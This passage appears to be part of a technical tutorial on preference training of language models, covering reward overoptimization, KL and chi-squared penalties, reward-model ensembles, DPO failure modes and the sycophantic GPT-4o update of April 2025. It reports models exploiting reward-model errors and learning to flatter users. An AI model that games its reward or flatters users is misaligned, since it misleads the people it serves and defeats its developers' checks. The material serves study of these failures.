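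The reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates fairly well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well. There is therefore good evidence that the win rate rises and then falls as the policy moves away from the reference, but only weak evidence for the exact formula of the curve.

The usual training statistics did not show where the win rate peaked. For DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at telling chosen from rejected responses had little or no relation to its win rate, and the loss was no better a guide, so someone has to judge what the model writes.

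### How much movement the data can support

None of this tells a developer how far to let the policy move after collecting, say, ten times as many labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all responses would suit any given prompt. With a divergence budget of K nats and M comparisons, no policy can gain more than

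σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The two terms come from separate limits. The best of N normal draws lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average, and picking it moves the policy about log N nats from the reference, so a limit of K nats allows a gain of roughly σ√(2K). The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The labels contain no information about other responses, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM.

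The budget K should therefore grow with log(pM), so ten times as much data adds log 10, or about 2.3 nats. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and a larger one lets the policy move further than the labels can guide it.

That figure is optimistic. To show that a policy can get near the limit, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, and the matching budget then grows by only 1.15 nats for each tenfold increase in comparisons. The reward grows slowly in either case. If every response suited every prompt, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the upper limit on reward by about 10%.

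The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to provide labels and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. Qwen3-4B-Instruct generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 300 pairs per prompt. For each proxy, the researchers found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 responses, then measured how that score changed as M increased from 600 to 300,000.

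The table shows how well four functions of M fitted these peaks for the smallest proxy with noiseless labels:

| Function of M | R² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

This is convincing evidence of sharply diminishing returns, but it barely distinguishes √log M from log M. √log M fitted slightly better for the larger proxies, and the difference was statistically significant. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, R² fell to between 0.947 and 0.963, and log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

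The rule about 2.3 nats is less certain than the fits make it appear, because they test how high the gold score peaks, while the rule concerns the divergence at which it peaks. The experiments increased M only by adding prompts, so they don't show the effect of more labels on the same prompts. The labels came from a model, and the researchers never trained a policy. They selected among finished responses, or reweighted them with the formula for the best penalised policy. PPO uses nats less efficiently, so adding 2.3 to a PPO budget would be a guess. Because p is unknown, a developer can at most use the law to adjust a budget that already works.

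### Small divergences that hide large changes

All of these budgets use KL divergence to measure risk. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this measure can fail when the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Some policies then earn an arbitrarily high score with an arbitrarily small divergence, yet are no better than the starting model.

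The trick is to produce enormous scores very occasionally. Suppose a policy behaves like the reference except that it exceeds some huge score slightly more often. The table compares a reference that exceeds a score t with probability 1/t² (a heavy tail) to one that does so with probability e⁻ᵗ (a light tail).

| Score exceeded | How often the policy does so | Added to the average score | KL with heavy tail | KL with light tail |
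|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | At least 10 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | At least 10 | 0.001 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain requires less divergence from the reference policy the more extreme the responses are, while with the light tail it always requires about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty raises the true quality of the best policy's responses, without limit if true quality is unbounded.

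They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for text from Llama 2 7B Chat looked roughly normal. The evidence was less clear for random strings of tokens. A search for strings that the better of the two models would wrongly score highly found none that scored above 2.24. The best string was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would diverge from the reference policy by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward.

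So heavy tails are probably not what usually goes wrong. A policy trained on its own samples would also have trouble finding a response that appears once in ten billion attempts, and a developer can rule out the heavy-tail failure by capping the reward. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of independence is the weaker part of the reassuring result. A reward model that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on the answer, and no theorem here guarantees a good outcome in that case. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why RLHF has worked with imperfect rewards.

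KL divergence also has a simpler weakness that doesn't depend on tails. It is an average, so it can hide a rare but serious change. If a policy raises the frequency of a terrible answer from one in a million to 1%, the divergence is only 0.08 nats. Moving the three-answer policy from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), which may be just what the labellers wanted, produces a larger divergence of 0.27 nats. Averaging over prompts has a similar effect, since a divergence of 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest averages 0.1 nats.

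### A penalty on the ratio itself

One remedy is to penalise large increases in probability more heavily. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which depends on the average ratio of the two probabilities instead of its logarithm:

χ² divergence = ½ × (average of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over the policy's responses − 1)

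| Change | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Terrible answer from one in a million to 1% | 0.08 | 50 |

The ratio matters because it limits how much the reward model's error can grow as the policy moves. If the labelled responses came from the reference policy, the reward model's average error on the new policy's responses is at most its root-mean-square error on the reference's responses, multiplied by the square root of the average ratio. In the second row the average ratio is about 101, so the average error could be about ten times the root-mean-square error on the reference's responses.

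χPO changes one line of DPO. Let w be the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference policy's. Where DPO uses log w, χPO uses w + log w and clips the resulting margin. Adding w corresponds to adding a χ² penalty to the KL penalty. If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy under the KL penalty alone can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β), while the combined penalty limits the factor to about 1 + R/β. With R = 5 and β = 0.5, those limits are about 22,000 and 11.

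The earlier example, in which the reward model mistakenly scores the rare and terrible answer D at 5, shows the effect.

| β | C and D under the KL penalty | C and D under the combined penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 5% | 34%, 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 31%, 62% | 48%, 0.7% |

The combined penalty almost eliminates D, but at β = 1 it also limits C, which really is better. Because the penalty treats overrated rare answers and excellent rare answers the same way, it is much better suited to a reward model that may be wrong than to a program that checks answers correctly.

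Huang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, χPO does about as well as any policy whose responses the reference covers well, which DPO does not achieve in general. The proof assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the best policy. Its error bound contains a factor of exp(2R), or about 22,000 for R = 5, so the bound is too loose for deciding how many labels to collect. Huang and colleagues also do not know how to find the best β from the data.

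A limit of 11 might be too strict for long responses. If a policy raises the log-probability of each token in a 200-token response by 0.05, the whole response becomes about 22,000 times as probable. The limit allows an average increase of only 0.012 per token, which might be too little for many ordinary improvements in style.

### Asking several reward models

The χ² penalty is a form of *pessimism*, which means scoring a response at the low end of the range consistent with the data when there is little data about it. Zhu and colleagues' correction for poorly covered answers works on the same principle. Developers can also estimate the uncertainty directly by training several reward models and checking where their scores differ.

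Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five models on the same labels with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores. In this invented example, one of the five badly overrates D:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2.2, 1.9, 2.0, 1.8, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
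| D | 12, 0, −1, 1, 0 | 2.4 | −1 | −9.3 |

The mean still selects D, but the other two rules select C. The researchers tested the three rules with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of up to 1.3 billion. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels, because people disagree about a quarter of the time. For best-of-n with 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization up to n = 12,500, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

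Overoptimization was harder to control with PPO. The cautious rules reduced it but needed a KL penalty to stop it, and a coefficient of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. This fits the finding that a penalty acts like early stopping. A strong penalty prevents the score from falling by keeping the policy near its starting point, whereas a better reward lets the policy move further before the score falls.

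An ensemble can only detect errors on which its members disagree. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't eliminate it, because all the members sometimes make the same mistake. Members that were pretrained separately worked better than members that differed only in fine-tuning, like those of Coste and colleagues. If all the labellers favour confident answers, every member will learn to favour them, and the variance between the members' scores will be close to zero.

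Ensembles also need a lot of memory. Five reward models with 8 billion parameters each take up 80 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less, such as a shared network with several final layers, or averaging the parameters of several models into one. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) instead looks for a measure of uncertainty to add to a single trained reward model.

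### Choosing a stopping point

No formula gives the right divergence in advance, and the learned score cannot be used to detect its own errors. Automatic rules help only with obvious failures. For example, the program in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stops a trial if the divergence grows too fast for several consecutive steps, or if the training reward drops sharply or stays at zero. An overoptimized run can pass both tests because its training reward is still rising.

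A very tight limit isn't automatically safe either. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes safety training designed to survive later fine-tuning. The researchers chose β by checking that the resulting divergence preserved helpfulness and kept the variety of outputs roughly constant. Within their limit, larger divergences left the model safer after fine-tuning. Their objective differs from the usual one, but the result is a reason to test several divergences instead of assuming the smallest is best.

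The most reliable test is to ask people about the policy's own responses:

1. Set aside a few hundred realistic prompts that neither the reward model nor the policy will use in training.
2. Save a copy of the policy at even steps in the square root of the KL divergence, for example at 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 nats. For DPO, save several copies within the first pass over the data.
3. Have people compare each copy's responses with those of the SFT model, in random order and without knowing which is which.
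4. Plot the win rate and the learned score against the divergence. If the score rises while the win rate falls, the policy has gone too far.
5. Choose the earliest copy whose win rate is close to the best.
6. Read the responses with the highest scores and the largest log-ratios, and check the divergence for each type of prompt, since averages can hide rare failures.
7. Test the chosen copy again on new prompts with new judgements.

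The last step corrects for luck. If six copies all have a true win rate of 60%, and people judge 400 responses from each, the highest measured win rate will average about 63%.

Exact comparisons are costly. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between win rates of 60% and 65%, a developer needs about 1,500 judgements of each copy. At the 74 cents per comparison in the earlier study of personalised chatbots, that is about $1,100 in wages per copy. But the hump is fairly flat at the top, so a rough answer is usually enough. The developer can also use a second reward model to monitor the run between rounds of human judgement. If the second model's score starts to fall while the first's rises, the developer should collect more human judgements. Agreement between the two may only mean that they share an error.

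If the win rate peaks too early to be useful, the developer can collect comparisons of the chosen copy's responses, refit the reward model and continue training from that copy. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that the fitted constants stay the same in every round and that the distances moved in each round sum to the total distance d. Splitting d into k rounds then adds β × d × log k to the gold score. With the constants used earlier for reinforcement learning, two rounds would raise the gain from 1.8 to about 3.0. They did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

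## Finding faults in direct preference training

Comparing a policy's responses with the SFT model's can show that training made the policy worse, but not why. In DPO and similar methods, the reason often appears in numbers the training program already computes, such as the separate log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses.

### The preferred response becomes less likely

In likelihood displacement, the chosen response becomes less probable even though the DPO loss falls. Log-ratios of −3 and −8 for the chosen and rejected responses give the same margin and loss as +2 and −3, but in the first case the policy produces the chosen response only a twentieth as often as the reference does.

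The lost probability has to go to other responses. Suppose the label prefers C to A in the three-answer example. The two trained policies in this table have the same loss, because the log-ratios of C and A differ by 5 in both:

| Log-ratios of C and A | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (start) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| +1 and −4 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| −3 and −8 | 0.0002 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The policy in the last row has learned to avoid A, but it answers B 99% of the time, and nobody labelled B.

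In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

The chosen responses' implicit reward can fall during training while the responses remain more probable than at the start. *ACPO* (2026) logged a DPO run on a model that handles images and text. The chosen responses' reward rose, began to fall after about 1,000 steps and ended near +2, while the rejected responses' reward fell to −25. The paper treats this as displacement, but a reward of +2 means the chosen responses were still more probable than under the reference.

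Some displacement may be unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument that applies when the reference policy's responses have the same distribution as the chosen ones, as they might after SFT on the chosen responses. The average log-ratio over the reference's own responses is minus the forward KL divergence, so it cannot be positive. For example, if the probabilities of three responses change from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the average is −0.27. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) object that the assumption is often unrealistic, because the reference policy commonly generates the rejected responses too.

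#### Where the probability goes

Razin and colleagues looked for displacement in a simple setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model responded with a single token for agreement or disagreement. After SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained the model with DPO on one prompt per run. The preferred token's probability fell in every run. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

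| Model | Label | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |

Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, large datasets, long responses or the SFT stage. None of these is necessary, since displacement also happened with one prompt and one-token responses, and in models that skipped SFT. Switching from DPO to IPO did not prevent it.

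This happens because a language model scores each possible next token by multiplying that token's vector by an internal vector computed from the text so far. A DPO update moves the internal vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose "No" is chosen over "Never", and the vectors have only one coordinate, representing agreement, with +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". "No" minus "Never" is +1, so the update moves the internal vector towards agreement. A step of size 1 changes the scores of "Yes", "No" and "Never" by +1, −1 and −2. "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained on both. Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, so the effect is less clear-cut.

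The same arithmetic can also improve a policy. Song and colleagues describe three equally probable responses with the vectors (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose the responses are excellent, fair and poor, in that order, and every label marks the fair one as better than the poor one. The update direction is (½, −½), which raises the probability of the excellent response. By the time the three probabilities reach 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, the fair response has lost about two-thirds of its probability, but the policy is much better. A developer therefore has to read samples from the policy to find out whether displacement is harmful.

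#### Which pairs cause it

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that a developer can compute for every pair before training, with one pass over the data. Let s⁺ be the sum of the internal vectors from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and s⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. The *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) is

CHES = s⁺ · s⁻ − s⁺ · s⁺

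If s⁺ is (3, 0), a rejected response with s⁻ = (4, 1) scores 12 − 9 = 3, and one with s⁻ = (1, 3) scores 3 − 9 = −6. The higher score indicates a greater risk of displacement.

To test the score, researchers trained models on sets of 512 pairs taken from five points in its range. The chosen responses lost more probability on sets with higher scores and gained probability on low-scoring sets. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not identify the harmful pairs. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. The products of the internal vectors are nearly always positive, so extra tokens in the rejected response raise the score.

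#### Training on refusals that reduced refusals

The most worrying result came from safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and had each generate two responses to every prompt. They used a judge model to identify refusals and labeled refusals as preferred over other responses. When both or neither of the responses were refusals, a reward model chose the preferred one.

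DPO on these labels cut Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell similarly on the test prompts. The training had no goal besides refusal, so the drop was not a trade-off with helpfulness.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. These pairs resemble a preference for "No" over "Never". Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the other's, and answers that complied with the request became more likely. Training separately on pairs in which neither response was a refusal did similar damage.

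#### Comparing the remedies

Displacement may not need fixing in general chat, where many responses are acceptable, but it is more dangerous when few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point about mathematics and reasoning, where several studies found that DPO tended to make models worse.

Filtering worked best in the refusal experiment. Razin and colleagues adjusted the CHES score for length and trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, which prevented the fall in refusals. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusals fell again when they kept more. Training on human-labelled responses from a varied set of models also prevented the fall.

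This complicates the case for on-policy data. Two samples from the same model are more likely to be near-duplicates, so a developer who generates pairs from the current policy should keep the pairs whose responses clearly differ. For safety training, a simple first step is to pair refusals only with responses that comply.

Another remedy adds an SFT term for the chosen response:

loss = DPO loss + α × SFT loss(chosen)

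Lambert explains that this keeps the chosen text probable in absolute terms, not just relative to the rejected text. The pair with log-ratios of −3 and −8 now has a higher loss than the pair with +2 and −3. The difference is 5α if the program sums the tokens' losses but 0.025α if it averages them over 200 tokens, so a value of α that works in one program could be far too weak in another.

In the refusal experiment, the SFT term stopped refusals from falling but raised them less than filtering did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that chosen responses largely kept their probability when training included such a term, but it did not test training without one.

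Keeping the chosen response's probability from falling doesn't necessarily produce a better model. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), DPO with an SFT term scored 4.25 and 8.45 on two measures of alignment, compared with 9.37 and 16.77 for plain DPO. Cal-DPO, which calibrates the implicit rewards to stop the chosen response's reward from falling, scored about as low, at 4.56 and 7.45. The paper's method uses difficult pairs in the SFT stage instead of discarding them.

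*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* included Cal-DPO among its 20 loss functions, and none was significantly better than DPO on school mathematics after correction for multiple comparisons. ORPO, which has a built-in SFT term, scored highest, at 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%. But SFT alone reached 54.4% in the same study's main comparison, so the SFT term may account for ORPO's lead.

A more theoretical remedy changes the divergence behind the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the DPO loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the labelled responses. The KL penalty depends on t log t, where t is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. This is lowest at t = 0.37, so under this objective the best policy cuts every labelled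 response to at most 37% of its reference probability, provided some unlabelled response has at least as high a reward.

Their loss, SquaredPO, uses ½(log t)² instead, which is lowest at t = 1. If β = 0.1 and the chosen response keeps its reference probability, DPO has to lower the rejected response to 0.7% of its reference probability to reach a margin of 0.5, while SquaredPO only has to lower it to 27%. SquaredPO's updates therefore fade after smaller changes in probability. When they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed competitively with DPO. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) proposes another loss, Bounded-DPO, which guarantees a minimum probability for the chosen response. The paper reports better results than DPO's, though limited hardware restricted the range of models tested.

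The results favour checking the pairs before changing the loss. The evidence is clearest for filtering, but it comes from small datasets of unsafe prompts, and discarding 85% of a general chat dataset could easily do more harm than good.

### The policy drifts outside the dataset

DPO's derivation starts from a KL penalty over all responses, but the final loss doesn't change if the policy drifts from the reference policy on unlabelled responses or on prompts outside the dataset.

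Song and colleagues show how a small error on the labelled responses can allow a large drift from the reference policy. Suppose the reference gives A and C half the time each and never gives B. With β = 0.1, training fits the rewards of A and C to within 0.01, but both implicit rewards are too low by that amount. Their log-ratios are then 0.1 too low, so A and C together have only about 90% of the probability, and B gets the other 10%. The KL divergence is infinite because the reference never gives B. If the reference gave B with probability 10⁻¹² instead, B alone would add about 2.4 nats to the divergence.

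Reinforcement learning prevents this by measuring its penalty on the policy's own samples. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the best policy's divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β, because a policy that diverged further would do worse on the objective than the reference itself. This limit can be loose (R = 5 and β = 0.1 allow 100 nats), but DPO has no such limit.

DPO's general guarantee requires *coverage*, meaning that there is a number C such that no possible policy gives any response more than C times as often as the reference does. The shortfall from the best policy is then at most proportional to C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of the implicit rewards on the reference's responses. If the reference gives some response a probability of 10⁻⁵², C must be at least 10⁵², which makes the guarantee useless. Reinforcement learning needs such a limit only for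 policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference, although Song and colleagues acknowledge that even this limit can be large.

The proof shows that some policies fit the labels well and are still arbitrarily bad, but not that training will find one. To check, a developer can sample the policy's responses to prompts from outside the dataset every few hundred steps and estimate its KL divergence from the reference policy. If the divergence keeps rising while the log-ratios on the labelled responses hold steady, the policy is drifting on responses that the loss doesn't constrain.

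HyPO, the hybrid method that combines the DPO loss with a KL penalty on fresh samples, addresses this directly. Song and colleagues compared it with DPO on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge and three runs for each result:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
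| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The penalty helped, but the policies still moved far from the reference policy. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a divergence of 27 nats is at least 0.5 nats per token. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, from 8.10 to 7.75, while the score after HyPO was 8.09. The drawback is that HyPO has to generate text during training.

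Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* that "Hi there" and "Hit there" are close as strings of tokens but far apart in meaning. They therefore train two additional networks to distinguish the policy's internal vectors from the reference's, one for chosen responses and one for rejected ones, and penalise the policy when the networks succeed. They report better chat results and more robustness to unfamiliar inputs. But the penalty still uses only responses from the dataset, so it can't replace measuring divergence on fresh samples.

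### The reference favours the rejected response

Suppose the reference gives the rejected response a log-probability 5 nats higher than the chosen one's, and training reduces the gap to 1 nat. The policy still makes the rejected response more likely, but its margin relative to the reference is already −1 − (−5) = +4, so the DPO update weakens. Yuan, Yu and colleagues call this *premature satisfaction* in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (2026).

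How much the update weakens depends on β and on the size of the gaps. The last two columns give the σ factor in the update, with the reference's actual margin and with a margin of zero:

| β | Reference margin | Policy margin | Factor in DPO | Factor with a neutral reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | −1 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | −5 | −1 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | −50 | −10 | 0.02 | 0.73 |

At the common setting of β = 0.1, a gap of 5 nats does little harm. The problem becomes serious with gaps of tens of nats, which are easy to reach in long responses.

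Using a better reference only partly solves this. Yuan and colleagues measured the gaps on the UltraFeedback dataset with three versions of Llama 3 8B. Even the best of them, which had already gone through preference training with SimPO, gave the rejected response a higher probability in about 45% of pairs. Some of these gaps may have little to do with quality, because a longer response usually has a lower total log-probability.

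Their remedy replaces the reference's margin with zero whenever it is negative, and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. They call the method Hybrid-DPO, or HyPO for short, but it is unrelated to Song and colleagues' method and uses no fresh samples. In the example, the relative margin becomes −1, which makes the update strong again.

When only the loss differed, the policy favoured the chosen response in 60.4% of held-out pairs, up from 55.9% with DPO, and its responses won 55.9% of direct comparisons. The paper's headline average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO also depends on a better reference and an extra margin of 10. In tests on Llama 3 8B, the full recipe beat DPO by 8.9 points on average, and changing only the treatment of negative margins accounted for 4.7 of those points.

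Longer answers may explain part of the gain on some models. On Mistral 7B Instruct, the full recipe raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 31.4% to 47.9%, but the win rate corrected for length rose only from 35.1% to 38.9%.

Whether DPO's weak update is a fault depends on how much the developer trusts the reference policy. With β = 1, a reward difference of 2 and a reference margin of −5, the best policy under the usual objective has a margin of −3, so it still favours the rejected response. If the reference is right and the label is wrong, the weak update is useful, and Yuan and colleagues warn that their method may amplify labelling errors of this kind.

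A developer can find these pairs before training using only the stored log-probabilities, then read a sample of those with the most negative reference margins. Mislabelled pairs need relabelling. If the labels are right and length does not explain the gap, a stronger reference or the modified loss is worth trying.

### The wrong β or learning rate

Programs often log implicit rewards, which are log-ratios multiplied by β. A reward of −0.3 for the chosen response means a log-ratio of −3 at β = 0.1 but −30 at β = 0.01, so the same reward curve can describe a small change or a much larger one. Dividing the logged rewards by β makes runs with different β comparable.

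The loss is not comparable across values of β either, because β hardly affects how fast the log-ratios move early in training. Suppose the chosen and rejected log-ratios are 2 nats apart after 100 steps:

| β | Margin | Loss | σ factor in the next update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

All three policies have moved equally far from the reference, although the run with β = 1 appears to have learned the most. If β is too large for the task, the loss drops quickly, the log-ratios level off within a few nats of each other, and the samples barely change. If β is too small, the loss falls slowly while the log-ratios keep moving apart, and the divergence on fresh samples keeps growing.

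A learning rate that is too low also leaves the samples unchanged, but the loss stays near its starting value of 0.69. If the learning rate is too high, both log-ratios may fall sharply within the first few dozen steps, the loss may fluctuate and the samples may become repetitive. A developer can distinguish this from a β that is too small by repeating the start of the run at a third of the learning rate. If the log-ratios no longer fall sharply, the original learning rate was too high.

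The loss on held-out pairs measures overconfidence, which accuracy does not. Suppose the policy orders 70% of these pairs correctly, and its margins are the same size on every pair, right or wrong. The average loss is 0.62 if the margins are 0.5. If they are 2, the loss is 0.73, which is worse than before training, even though accuracy is still 70%. A rising held-out loss is a reason to test an earlier checkpoint, but win rates are a better guide to which checkpoint writes best.

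There is little published evidence on choosing β. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) varied β in a modified form of DPO. The score on AlpacaEval 2 was highest at β = 0.3, but truthfulness fell noticeably as β grew. A developer should therefore test several values on the tasks that matter.

In this table, log-ratios are in nats, before multiplication by β.

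| What to log | Pattern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen log-ratio | Below zero and falling while the loss falls | Likelihood displacement |
| KL on fresh samples | Rising while log-ratios on the dataset hold steady | Drift outside the dataset |
| Policy margin and relative margin | Policy margin negative, relative margin positive | The reference favours the rejected response |
| Loss and both log-ratios | Loss near 0.69, log-ratios near zero | Learning rate too low |
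| Loss and both log-ratios | Loss still near 0.6, log-ratios 20 nats apart | β too small |
| Loss and both log-ratios | Low loss, log-ratios a few nats apart, samples unchanged | β too large |
| Loss and both log-ratios | Both log-ratios plunge early, loss jumps about | Learning rate too high |
| Held-out loss | Rising while training loss falls | Overconfidence, often from too many passes |

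## When the labels favour the wrong behaviour

A KL penalty limits how far training moves a policy from the reference policy, but not in which direction. If people's labels favour a bad behaviour that the reference policy already shows occasionally, training can make that behaviour common with very little divergence.

Suppose 5% of the reference policy's responses flatter the user. Training raises this share to 50% and keeps everything else in proportion, so each flattering response becomes 10 times as probable and every other response about half as probable. The divergence is

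0.5 × log(0.5/0.05) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.95) = 1.15 − 0.32 = 0.83 nats

| Share of flattering responses after training | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.83 |
| 90% | 2.38 |
| 100% | 3.00 |

Ziegler and colleagues set targets of 6 and 10 nats for the KL divergence from the reference policy, with responses of only 24 tokens. A policy could flatter every user and stay well within either target.

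When β is small, even a weak preference for flattery among labellers can make the policy flatter much more often. Raising the share of flattering responses from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds of flattery by 19, and the best policy does this when flattering responses have a reward 2.94β higher than the others. With β = 0.1 that difference is 0.29, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that labellers choose the flattering response 57% of the time. With β = 1, they would have to choose it 95% of the time.

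Reference policies usually have habits of this kind. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a mistaken belief. Every pretrained model leaned towards a wrong answer when the prompt attributed it to somebody, and leaned further if that person was a professor. Pretrained models rarely dropped a correct answer because the user objected, but every later version showed this behaviour, including those that had only gone through SFT. A penalty for moving away from an SFT model therefore keeps the policy close to a model that is already somewhat sycophantic.

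### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday the company had decided this behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

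The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI reports these changes as fact, but calls its explanation of the behaviour an "early assessment". It suspected that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had made the model sycophantic. It believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

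OpenAI had said more simply in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account describes a test that removed one change at a time, so they don't establish how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Neither mentions a KL penalty or says how far the model had moved.

Before release, scores on OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

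The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the model had just been trained on thumbs ratings. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do better in both training and the trial.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow behaviour or personality problems to block a launch, even when quantitative results were good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even small updates.

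### How much people prefer agreement

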